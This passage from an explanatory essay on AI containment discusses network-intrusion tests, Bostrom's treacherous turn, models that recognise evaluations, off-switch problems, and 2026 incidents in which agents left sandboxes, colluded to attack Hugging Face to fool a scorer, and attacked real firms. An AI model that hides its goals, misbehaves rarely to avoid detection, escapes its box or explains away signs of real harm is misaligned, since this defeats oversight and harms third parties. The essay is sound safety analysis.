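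Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence about this particular network. A model with a true success rate of 78% would manage such a streak only about one time in 20. How far the result applies to other networks depends on the conditions of the test, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several that helped the models:

- AISI had turned off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks.
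- Automated protection was running, but no person or AI was watching for intruders and responding to them.
- The team had turned off one set of Windows security features because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small, had no real users, and didn't use the cloud services on which most organisations rely.
- A setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

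Other conditions made the task harder. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, the models had no login credentials or internet access. They also worked without human help. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the design, cautioned that the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But it thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. Tests by the security firm Irregular also suggest that some targets are still beyond these models. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the challenges rated Hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any rated Elite.

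The proofs are consistent with the break-ins. Zero Energy's designers followed good practice but had not proved that its parts would behave correctly under attack. The 123 libraries have proofs, but each library is only one component, and the proofs cover a few specific failures. A box for an advanced AI would have many components, along with settings that people choose. AISI's setup error was a mistake in such a setting, made by people who were trying to build their hardest test. A proof would have caught it only if it covered the router's settings, which a proof about a library does not.

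The network result also shows how quickly a test of a box can go out of date. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an earlier simulation of a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in only three of ten attempts. If AISI had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy, the network would have looked secure. Unlike a test, which covers only the attackers tried, a proof like Moon and Varshney's covers every AI that has to act through the same boundary, including models nobody has built yet. The drug company should therefore put more weight on a narrow boundary with a proof than on a record of failed break-ins by earlier models.

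### The treacherous turn

Suppose the company has proved what it can about the box. It still can't prove that the AI will use its permitted actions well, because it has no precise definition of good behaviour for every situation and no way to derive the AI's behaviour from its billions of internal numbers. It has to rely mainly on observation. For months, the AI has produced good molecules and has not tried to get past its limits.

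This record could mislead the company if the AI cooperates only while that serves its own goals, a possibility Bostrom warned about in 2012. In *Superintelligence*, he uses the term "treacherous turn" for when such an AI becomes strong enough and stops cooperating without warning. Until then, an AI that understands its situation can foresee that people will retrain it or switch it off if it reveals bad goals, and that good behaviour will earn it more access.

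Greater intelligence could make an AI's safety record look better. A clumsy AI with bad goals might misbehave in the box and get caught, while a cleverer one would see why that was a mistake. People might notice that each new model caused fewer accidents than the last and conclude that smarter AIs are safer. Bostrom imagines an industry accumulating evidence of this kind, with accidents really declining until the trend reversed.

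The turn doesn't require a plan to deceive anyone. In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI has the goal of making its project's sponsor happy. At first, it can do this only by behaving in ways the sponsor likes. Later it becomes intelligent enough to work out that it could achieve its goal more fully by implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. Its goal was wrong from the start, but while its abilities were limited, it acted just as it would have with the right goal. If it had reported that it wanted the sponsor to be happy, the report would have been honest and true but wouldn't have revealed the problem.

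The more likely an unsafe AI would be to produce a good record, the less that record should reassure the company. Suppose the company is 90% confident before testing that the drug designer has safe goals, and an AI with safe goals passes the tests 99% of the time. If an unsafe AI would pass only 5% of the time, a pass raises the company's confidence to about 99.4%. If an unsafe AI would recognise the tests and pass 98% of the time, a pass raises it to only 90.1%. In the second case, 1,000 more tests of the same kind would add almost nothing, since an unsafe AI would recognise those too.

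### Telling a test from real use

The treacherous turn was a thought experiment in 2014, but researchers can now measure one of the abilities it depends on, which is telling tests from real use. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked language models which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that if given one test and one real case at random, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92. Both models and people were better at spotting tests of agents carrying out tasks than tests in the form of a chat.

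A model could recognise a test without behaving differently. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for a difference in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. The researchers found evidence that this awareness reduced covert behaviour, so they couldn't rule out that it explained part of the improvement. Both studies used models from 2025, which have since been replaced by much more capable ones.

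Developers can try to make tests that an AI can't distinguish from real use. To check the tests, they can safely measure how well an AI tells real cases from fake ones. They might also use recordings of real work as test material, or have one AI produce fakes while another tries to spot them. These methods would be most convincing for a system like the drug designer, which usually gets similar requests that are easy to imitate.

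Some situations are much harder to fake than to recognise. An AI could resolve to behave well until it sees the prime factors of a certain very large number. It could check the factors by multiplying them, but testers who couldn't factor the number themselves couldn't produce them in a test. A less contrived signal would be a major technical advance that the AI could verify and its testers couldn't invent. Waiting for such a signal is risky for the AI because its developers might replace it or improve their defences in the meantime.

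An AI could also avoid detection by misbehaving rarely. Suppose it can't tell tests from real opportunities to cause harm, so it takes a harmful action at random on one in 1,000 of the opportunities it sees. A company that ran 100 tests would have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. It would need about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance of catching at least one harmful action. If each test required a convincing imitation of a whole laboratory, the company might never run that many.

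### The test that nobody can safely run

Even a test that perfectly imitates a real event differs from that event. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the central difficulty in giving an AI safe motives "generalization without room for mistakes". People could find out directly what an AI would do with a real chance to cause a catastrophe by giving it one, but if the AI took it, they couldn't correct the error and try again. They have to train and test the AI in situations where failure would be tolerable and hope that its good behaviour carries over.

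Carlsmith doesn't think that this alone makes the problem hopeless. He is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him if given the chance, though his friend has never had one. Engineers also landed people on the moon without a string of failed landings to learn from. And an AI needs to behave well only in the dangerous situations it will actually meet, not in every imaginable one.

The AI case is harder than these for several reasons. Even in a safe test, people may be unable to tell whether an AI behaved well, particularly if the work is complicated or the question is whether the AI was honest. If they reward bad behaviour by mistake, they may reinforce it. They can't yet produce some of the situations they would like to test, and they don't understand the AI's internal workings well enough to make up for this. The AI may also be working against the people testing it.

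Carlsmith notes that the range of safe tests shrinks as AI becomes more capable, unless people's ability to limit its options grows at the same pace. The drug company can let a chemist chat with its current drug-design AI to see how it responds to an angry or careless user. That conversation might be dangerous if the AI were highly skilled at manipulation, and even running it on an ordinary network might be dangerous if it were highly skilled at hacking. In 2026, a test became a real incident when OpenAI agents left their test environment. A stronger box would let the company run more tests, so the quality of its evidence about the AI's goals depends partly on the box.

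Carlsmith thinks an AI's character is in one way much easier to study than a human's, because researchers can put the same AI through a vast number of situations at computer speed, change one detail at a time, and see how each kind of training alters its behaviour. He thinks people may soon have tested AIs far more thoroughly than they test the humans they trust most. He also doubts that every flaw in training leads to disaster, since an AI that sometimes cheats on its tasks need not want to take over the world. But test results are much better evidence if the AI isn't trying to distort them, and researchers would also need some way to establish that it isn't.

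The drug company could connect the laboratory in stages, allowing ten approved chemicals at first, then 200, then any chemical a supplier would sell. Carlsmith thinks good behaviour after a first real exposure to danger is meaningful evidence that the approach works, and that a safe and capable AI could help people prepare for the next exposure. But each increase in access brings a new chance of failure, and an AI waiting until the last stage to misbehave would behave well in all the earlier ones.

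## The step from weak boxes to research on safe goals

The drug company can't prove that its AI will behave well, and months of good behaviour in the box reveal little about the AI's goals. An obvious response is to work on the goals themselves. Yudkowsky and his employer, the Singularity Institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, defended a research programme of this kind for about twenty years. The weakness of boxes was one of their reasons. Written out in full, the argument has six steps:

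1. A superintelligence with unsafe goals would have reason to get out of its box.
2. No box that leaves it useful would hold it reliably.
3. A box that did hold would only buy time, because other developers may build a superintelligence without one.
4. So lasting safety has to come from the AI's goals.
5. Safe goals are hard to build, and developers can't add them at the last moment.
6. So research on safe goals has to start early.

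Instrumental convergence gives a superintelligence with unsafe goals a reason to escape its box, though Thorstad doubts that such an AI would seek enough power to endanger humanity. The role-plays and persuasion experiments suggest that a gatekeeper might not contain it, and people have to act on its output to get any use from it. However, a box that releases only a proof checker's verdict is useful to mathematicians and gives a hostile AI very little to work with, so it is too strong to say that no useful box would hold. It is more defensible to say that no box holds reliably when people must act on a superintelligence's output without being able to check it. New drugs and most of the other benefits people hope for would require acting on such output.

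The argument still needs support for its claims that a working box only buys time and that safe goals can't be added late. Steps 4 and 6 are conclusions, but they follow less directly than the word "so" implies.

### Why a working box only buys time

Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, object that confinement pits human intelligence against superhuman intelligence, and that we shouldn't be confident the humans would win. Even if they did, other development teams would probably not be far behind and might be less cautious. Governments would recognise human-level AI as a powerful tool, and a race to get it first could reward speed over safety.

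Suppose the drug company builds the first superintelligence and its box is perfect. Five rivals soon catch up, and each independently has a 20% chance per year of releasing an unsafe one. The chance that all five avoid this is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, for one year and about 11% for two years, and the company's box doesn't change either figure.

Yudkowsky makes the same point in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay that he revised in 2025. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking.) He expects that two years after one developer becomes able to destroy the world with AI, five others will be able to as well, because the necessary chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms. He argues that building something merely harmless, like a sponge, wouldn't stop a careless developer from destroying the world six months later.

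The same objection applies to a friendly AI with a modest job. An AI that only designed drugs wouldn't stop a rival's unsafe AI, however much it cared about patients. Yudkowsky accepts this, and says the first developers must use their AI for some "pivotal" task that stops anyone else from building one that destroys the world. His example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. He doesn't advocate doing this, but chose it as an example that slightly overstates the power needed. An AI that could do it could also kill everyone, so people would need to be able to trust its goals.

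The argument's unstated premise is therefore that an AI with safe goals could protect people from other AIs and a boxed AI couldn't. *Boxed AI*, a page on Arbital, gives a reason to doubt that a boxed AI could. Arbital was an explanatory website for which Yudkowsky wrote about alignment in the 2010s. The page describes the central difficulty of boxing as finding a channel that the AI can't use to manipulate people but that carries information important enough to change the course of events. A boxed AI might safely tell people that certain theorems have proofs, but nobody knew how to use that to save the world.

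Proofs have since become more useful than this example suggests. Claude's proofs about software libraries rule out some faults that attackers could exploit, but they don't stop a rival from training an unsafe AI. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that no output would be both powerful enough to save the world and simple enough for people to check first, since a plan beyond human ability would rely on facts that people don't know. Machine-checked proofs show that this isn't true of every difficult task, though it may be true of the one he has in mind. But his evidence is that people have looked for a suitable output and nobody has named one, so a single good example would refute him.

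### Boxes in Yudkowsky's later writing

Yudkowsky began with goals in *Creating Friendly AI*, although the six steps might suggest that he turned to them after finding boxes weak. Boxes have an equally small place in that work and in his next long work on the subject.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a friendly AI should start by working out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of box A his decision, and says his "volition" is to have box B. The AI would extrapolate the volitions of everyone alive and act where they strongly agreed. If those volitions were too confused or unpredictable, a young AI would call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down.

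Yudkowsky considers a safeguard that resembles containment, in which a "Last Judge" looks at the outcome the AI predicts and answers only yes or no before the programmers set the AI irrevocably in motion. The programmers could stop the AI but not steer the result, because he thinks steering it would amount to taking over the world. Like a gatekeeper, the Last Judge can refuse, but its purpose is to guard against programmers who have asked for the wrong thing rather than an AI that wants to get out. The check works only if the AI predicts the outcome honestly and waits for the answer, so the programmers must already have got much of its goal system right.

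Yudkowsky (2006) repeats his 2001 advice to design for an AI that no restraint can hold, in a chapter drafted for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He also warns against what he calls the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake, which is inferring what an AI will do from what it could do, without considering what it wants. His example is the argument that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes because a superintelligence could make cheesecakes the size of cities. Arguing that a superintelligence will escape because it could escape is the same mistake. The six-step argument therefore needs a premise about the AI's reasons for leaving as well as one about the weakness of the box.

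Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* deals most directly with how the two approaches fit together. It holds that people should design an advanced AI so that they and the AI never come into conflict. If the AI isn't ready to use the internet, they should first think about how to build one that wouldn't try to do anything there even if it got access. They may still disconnect the computer afterwards as a fallback. The article compares this to a nuclear power station, where engineers build a concrete shell in case the core melts, though they don't expect it to.

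The reason for this order is that an AI with a goal searches for ways to achieve it. If that search includes ways to reach the internet, the box works only if its designers have blocked every route the AI could consider, including routes no person has imagined. Arbital recommends making sure that the AI never searches for such routes. On this view, even a failed escape attempt should astonish the designers, and they should look for the assumption that was wrong.

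Yudkowsky ends one of the more than 30 items in *AGI Ruin* by writing that boxing "can only work on relatively weak AGIs" because human operators are not secure systems. He compares a gatekeeper with someone in the thirteenth century who sees the complete design of an air conditioner but can't tell why it cools the air, because the design depends on undiscovered physical laws. People also understand their own minds poorly, so a gatekeeper might see an AI's whole strategy and not understand why it would work.

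Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. In its online supplement, under the heading *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, they answer that developers won't. Fifteen years earlier, sceptics had told them that nobody would be foolish enough to give an advanced AI much freedom. By 2025 companies were connecting their AIs to the internet, letting them run code and giving them access to email and calendars, because a connected AI makes more money.

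Yudkowsky and Soares also think boxing wouldn't work if companies tried it. Even an AI that could talk to only one person could act in the physical world if that person built its inventions without fully understanding them. This holds even if the AI never changes anyone's mind, though Yudkowsky and Soares say that people often mistake it for a claim about persuasion.

The prediction that developers won't box their AIs now seems only partly right. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it trains its most advanced models without live internet access, a policy it adopted after a research model had gained limited access. The restriction applies only to training, since OpenAI still sells models that work online.

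### Why safe goals can't come last

Yudkowsky argues in the 2008 chapter that friendly AI can't be invented when it is first needed and then added to a finished design. Techniques such as neural networks grew more powerful over decades of small adjustments, but their inventors weren't thinking about friendliness, and people can't follow how the resulting systems make decisions. A company that reached superintelligence this way might have to start again with a different kind of system to get goals it could trust, and it would have little time.

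Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, compared this with aircraft software in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). Engineers writing an autopilot use a very different architecture from engineers who just want an efficient solution with little design effort. He called the analogy imperfect. The clearest difference is that engineers know what a safe autopilot would do, but there is no agreed specification of good behaviour for a superintelligence.

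Yudkowsky gives a further reason in his essay *Ghosts in the Machine*. An AI has only the impulses its code produces. People often imagine a friendly AI as a selfish AI with an added conscience that overrules its natural impulses, but Yudkowsky says that programmers should build the conscience, "and that is the AI". On this view, the company can't finish the drug designer and then add the conscience, because the part that chooses between molecules already chooses according to some goal.

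An off switch is the clearest example of how hard it is to add even one safe preference. If the drug-designing AI values finishing its search at 10 points and being shut down at 0, it has a reason to stop anyone from pressing the switch. If the programmers raise the value of a shutdown to 11, it has a reason to get someone to press it. At exactly 10, it is indifferent between the two outcomes, so it has no reason to keep the switch working and might let it fail during an upgrade.

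Arbital describes other patches that fail. If the AI's goal is to let people press the button whenever they wish, it may try to influence what they wish. If its goal is to switch itself off after someone presses the button, it may first build a second AI to finish its task. Designers could try to make an AI that never thinks about the button, but any accurate model of its surroundings would include the button. Arbital lists how to build an AI that truly accepts the button as an open problem. Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* that MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for such an agent.

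He also argues there that an AI's abilities carry over to new situations better than its goals do. Training corrects an AI's false beliefs because they lead to failed predictions, but it doesn't correct a wrong goal that produces the right behaviour throughout training. His example is human evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people intelligent enough to walk on the moon and invent contraception. This is a single case, and training differs from evolution in many ways, but Yudkowsky gives it a lot of weight because no other process has yet produced general intelligence.

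Yudkowsky thinks people would solve these problems within a hundred years if they could retry as often as they liked, but he expects them to get only one attempt when AI first reaches a dangerous level of ability. He had also argued in 2004 that the passage of time helps careless developers, because more computing power makes it easier to try designs until something works but doesn't help anyone make an AI friendly.

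These points make a good case for starting early if the early work will apply to the AI that eventually gets built. Suppose research on safe goals takes 15 years and people will recognise the danger 5 years before it arrives. To finish in time, the research must begin at least 10 years before people recognise the danger. But MIRI's early work was about an AI that programmers write by hand and that rewrites its own code. The leading AI companies instead trained neural networks on human writing, so part of the head start was less useful than the calculation suggests.

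### From friendly AI to a halt

Even if every premise about boxes is true, the argument shows at most that people would need safe goals if they built a superintelligence. It doesn't show that safe goals are achievable, just as the failure of one treatment doesn't show that another will work.

Yudkowsky offers separate reasons for thinking that safe goals are possible. In the chapter drafted in 2006, he points out that anyone who calls friendly AI impossible is making a claim about every possible mind. That includes human minds, and some people are kind and wish they were kinder. He tells critics who say that a powerful AI could rewrite its own goals that a friendly AI would have no motive to do so, which is much the same answer he gave in 2001.

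In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that work. *If Anyone Builds It* also treats alignment as possible in principle, unlike getting good results from an unaligned AI in a box. None of this shows that anyone will find the method in time. As early as 2006, Yudkowsky thought it more likely that the problem was solvable but that nobody would get around to solving it.

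The conclusion also passes over the option of not building a superintelligence at all. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues considered a treaty to restrict the research but expected it to be hard to enforce, so they made friendly AI the institute's main approach. In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A single project might build the first friendly AI, but a ban on a dangerous technology fails if one capable group ignores it. In the 2013 conversation, he described the people MIRI was gathering as a community that does research rather than one that tries to influence somebody else.

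By 2022 Yudkowsky no longer expected research on safe goals to succeed in time. Astral Codex Ten's *Practically a Book Review* describes well-funded safety teams at OpenAI, DeepMind and several universities, all reporting slow but encouraging progress, while he said their clever solutions would fail. In *AGI Ruin* he says he would accept a powerful AGI that carried out a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought people were not on course to achieve even this.

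MIRI changed its strategy accordingly. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that the institute would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. It now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans until people understood such systems far better. Yudkowsky and Soares argued for a worldwide halt in their 2025 book for general readers.

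MIRI had come to prefer the kind of agreement it once thought too hard to enforce, because it now thought the alternative, a research programme, would probably fail. It still hadn't found an easy way to enforce such an agreement. Yudkowsky had written in 2022 that even if every powerful developer held back, this would only delay the danger unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide.

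A halt to AI development, like a box, gives researchers more time. Unlike a box, it applies to every developer, so it also deals with rivals. If the halt is meant to be temporary, people still need research on safe goals for whatever they build afterwards. But as long as the halt holds, that research doesn't have to be finished before a rival releases an AI.

### Whether one AI would outgrow everyone

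The economist Robin Hanson doubts that any one AI would suddenly outgrow all restraint. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects an exchange that began on a shared blog in 2008 ("foom" is a nickname for a hard takeoff). In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), Yudkowsky predicts that an AI will become able to improve itself, and that each gain will lead to further gains until it nears the limits of its hardware. He expects this to happen in a single project, which will leave everyone else far behind.

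Hanson thinks that most progress comes from many small innovations, which different people make and then sell, copy or share. Farming and industry each made economies grow much faster, but no single workshop took over the world. He therefore expects advanced AI to raise growth across an economy with many competing systems. If he is right, the drug company's AI would never be much more capable than every other AI, and people could use those others to check its molecules and guard its box.

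Yudkowsky's prediction could fail even if an AI can improve itself, because each improvement might make the next one harder to find, as a reader objected in the discussion of *What I Think, If Not Why*. If every gain in ability makes possible another half as large, a first gain of 10 points never leads to more than 20 points in total. If every gain makes possible one that is 10% larger, the total has no limit except the hardware. Neither debater could measure which case applied. Hanson's prediction also has weaknesses, because rivals can't copy work that is kept secret. As someone replied to him in the same discussion, keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but not unheard of.

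The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2016), thought that Hanson had won. He also objected to Yudkowsky's premise that AIs are "not automatically nice", because humans aren't either. He thought the premise should be that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. He found this plausible, mainly because many governments would build such AIs on purpose, but no more frightening than the governments themselves. His comparison depends on Hanson being right about speed, because an AI that had outgrown everyone would have no rivals of similar ability, as a brutal government does.

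Several companies now have advanced models of broadly similar ability, which fits Hanson's view better than the idea of a lone AI in a basement. This doesn't settle the question, because Yudkowsky's claim is about what happens after AI can do most of the work of improving itself. Having many AIs also might not protect people. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that 20 superintelligences with different goals would probably cooperate with one another and leave humanity out.

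Other critics accept that AI may be dangerous but expect people to improve its safety as they go. The philosopher Colin Allen, in a reply printed with Yudkowsky's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012), argues that engineers always work by repeatedly testing and refining designs they have inherited. He says Yudkowsky's advice to choose the right target is like telling a stockbroker to buy low and sell high. Foresight Institute's *Do We Need Friendly AI?* predicts that people will devise many minor measures as problems arise, rather than find a single solution. A forum critique, *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, suggests that the people building an AI may be better placed than the Singularity Institute (SI) to develop its safety mechanisms. It adds that a project free to ignore friendliness would probably finish before one that insisted on a proof of it.

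On this view, the drug company could improve the box and the AI's goals together. Each model would be a little more capable than the last, and the company would learn from its failures while they were still small. Boxes would only have to hold AIs that people partly understood. Research would still need to begin before superintelligence arrived, but most of the useful work would happen alongside development rather than decades before it.

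Yudkowsky replies that some problems won't appear while failures are still small. One is that an AI may deliberately look more aligned than it is to deceive its programmers. He guesses that this problem would appear about as early as the average one, which would mean that about half of them appear only after AIs have begun to hide their goals.

He expected this kind of deception to emerge in superintelligent systems, but OpenAI's o3, which took covert actions in the 2025 tests, was far from superintelligent. People could therefore study a form of the problem early, as the gradual view predicts. Their findings may not apply to a much more capable AI, which would have more options and be harder to catch.

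### What alignment training achieves now

The companies that train language models now have direct evidence about how well they can shape an AI's goals. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues ran experiments on older versions of Claude at Anthropic. One of their tests measured how often the model misbehaved in fictional dilemmas. When they trained the model to advise people about ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on this test fell to about zero.

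In training, the model advised other people about hard choices, while the test made it face such a choice itself, so it had apparently learned something that carried over. Kutasov and colleagues also improved the model by training it on stories about AIs that behave well, and on documents about its constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should act and why. By contrast, when they trained it directly on cases like those in the test, it scored better on the test but did no better in separate audits.

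A company that trained only on the cases it was worried about could therefore mistake a better score for better goals. The results also give some support to Yudkowsky's 2001 idea that an AI will apply a rule more widely if it understands the reasons for it. He had in mind an AI whose only final goal was friendliness, while Anthropic trained a language model whose goals nobody can inspect directly. The experiments therefore support teaching reasons more than they support his theory of why it should work.

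These results leave the larger question open, because the models may have recognised the test and were far from superintelligent. If Yudkowsky is right that goals carry over less well than abilities, people would see good results on weaker models whether the method was about to fail or would keep working.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Jack Lindsey, December 2026), written for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside the company's models, is less encouraging. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The experiments in May show that some kinds of training can carry over, which is compatible with Lindsey's account of what often happens in practice.

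People could rely less on behaviour if they could read an AI's goals directly. Lindsey reports that fully explaining how a model works has proved difficult, so the team no longer makes this its main aim. Translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text has gone better, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but they aren't yet reliable enough to be a main defence. The team now prioritises safety work that can produce results within 18 months, a much shorter horizon than Yudkowsky had in mind when he argued for an early start.

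## Whether an escape is a failure of the box or of the AI's goals

People who expect AI safety to improve gradually rely on failures being small enough to learn from. Several such failures happened in 2026, when AI agents got out of test environments or weakened the systems that monitored them. Observers disagree about whether the boxes or the AIs were at fault.

### Two questions to ask about an escape

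Suppose an engineer at the drug company leaves a network cable plugged in by mistake. Training has rewarded the drug designer for molecules that bind tightly, so it uses the connection to break into a rival's database and copy the results. The head of security blames the cable, and the head of research blames the AI's goals. Two questions help to sort this out:

1. Would a sound box have prevented the harm, with the same AI inside?
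2. Would an AI with better goals have stayed inside the same box?

In this case, both the box and the AI's goals failed. If the engineer had unplugged the cable, the AI couldn't have reached the database. An AI that cared about other people's property would have left the database alone, and might have reported the cable. Evidence that the box failed is therefore not evidence that the AI's goals were sound. The answer is different for other accidents.

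| | Better goals would have prevented it | Better goals would not have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| **A sound box would have prevented it** | The AI uses the stray cable to steal a rival's data. | The AI has good reason to think the cable leads to a simulator. It sends a practice order, and a real supplier ships a dangerous chemical. |
| **A sound box would not have prevented it** | The AI tells the chemist that a molecule it knows to be poisonous is safe. | The AI honestly proposes a molecule that does harm nobody could have foreseen. |

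The questions are useful only if "sound" and "better" have fixed meanings. If a sound box is whatever would have stopped the AI, the answer to the first question is always yes. Here, a sound box is one that works as its makers intended, and better goals are the ones the makers were trying to give the AI. The AI with better goals must also have the real AI's abilities and information, since an AI that knew more might behave differently for that reason alone.

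### An AI that Anthropic told to escape

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that an early version of its model Claude Mythos Preview had escaped from a restricted test computer. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) explains that the model had been told to try. It reached the internet and messaged the researcher in charge, but it also published details of its escape online, which nobody had asked it to do.

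A sound box would have prevented both the escape and the publication. Better goals would not have prevented the escape, because an obedient AI would also have tried to escape, but they would probably have led the AI to stop after sending the message.

The model also bypassed network restrictions without being told to. According to Anthropic's system card, the safety report released with the model, it tried to do this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. It was looking for data that would give it a shortcut, and in every case Anthropic observed, it used its access only for the assigned task.

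Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes Mythos Preview as the company's best-aligned model to date, and rates the overall risk as very low but higher than for earlier models. A better-aligned model can still be more dangerous if it is more capable. If it misbehaves half as often as the previous model but does ten times as much damage each time, it does five times as much harm overall.

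### A test score and another company's servers

The agents that entered Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI can attack a program through one specified flaw. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI reports that no model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

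*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 joined the attack. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks, but they believed that an automatic scorer would read their records and fail them for cheating. They hoped to find out from Hugging Face's systems how to fool it. OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, so they could have received full marks without attacking anyone.

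A sound box would have prevented the attack, because OpenAI had intended to keep the agents off the internet. But the agents needed software packages, so OpenAI gave them an internal service that supplied these, and they got out through a previously unknown flaw in it. OpenAI also missed chances to intervene. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) covers the earlier signs. By OpenAI's account, agents had begun leaving each other messages in May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the team on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

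Better goals would also have prevented the attack. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and one reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a person, and only three to six that considered doing so.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes an experiment that comes close to testing the effect of goals directly. Anthropic's researchers ran several Claude models in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. The ordinary Claude Opus 4.8 never attacked, but a variant they had trained to be more willing to cheat attacked in 38% of runs. The box was the same, so the difference came from training. The experiment used Claude rather than OpenAI's models. The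 researchers made the attack easy on purpose, so the experiment measures willingness to attack rather than ability.

### Four tests with an open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reports three incidents in which Claude had entered the systems of real organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth in records that the first review had missed, then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

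In all four incidents, Claude had to break into a fictional organisation's computer and find a hidden piece of information. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access. But the security firm Irregular had built the environment, and a misunderstanding between the two companies had left it connected to the internet. The instructions also didn't specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack.

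| Model | What it did | What it made of the signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Made its target unreachable by accident, tried eight times to end the task, then entered an outside organisation's system | Treated the system as part of the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, and copied and deleted user data | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it had permission |
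| Internal research model | Lost its target when the test software shut it down, then entered an unrelated organisation's system | Decided that the internet was a replica, but later recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that 15 outside computers installed, and used a security company's login details to enter its database | Explained the signs away |

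Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the box had been sound, with the tests cut off from the internet as intended. It is harder to tell whether better goals would have prevented them, because Claude had been told something false. An AI with excellent goals might attack a real company if it had good reason to think the company was fictional. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this explanation and judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

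### Why Anthropic changed its judgement

By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' behaviour was misaligned in two ways. Their reasoning was biased, because they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. They were also reckless, because they kept working on the task even when this could harm others.

Mythos 5 was the most worrying case. Early in its run, it reasoned that publishing the software would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems it reached gave the year as 2026, which was the actual year. When security companies' automatic scanners installed its software, it assumed the scanners were part of the exercise. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident,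 the model had clearly acknowledged signs that the systems were real in only about 1% of its steps.

The researchers then tested whether the false belief explained the behaviour. They replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, but strengthened the evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in about 45% of them, the same as before. This suggests that the false belief was not the whole cause.

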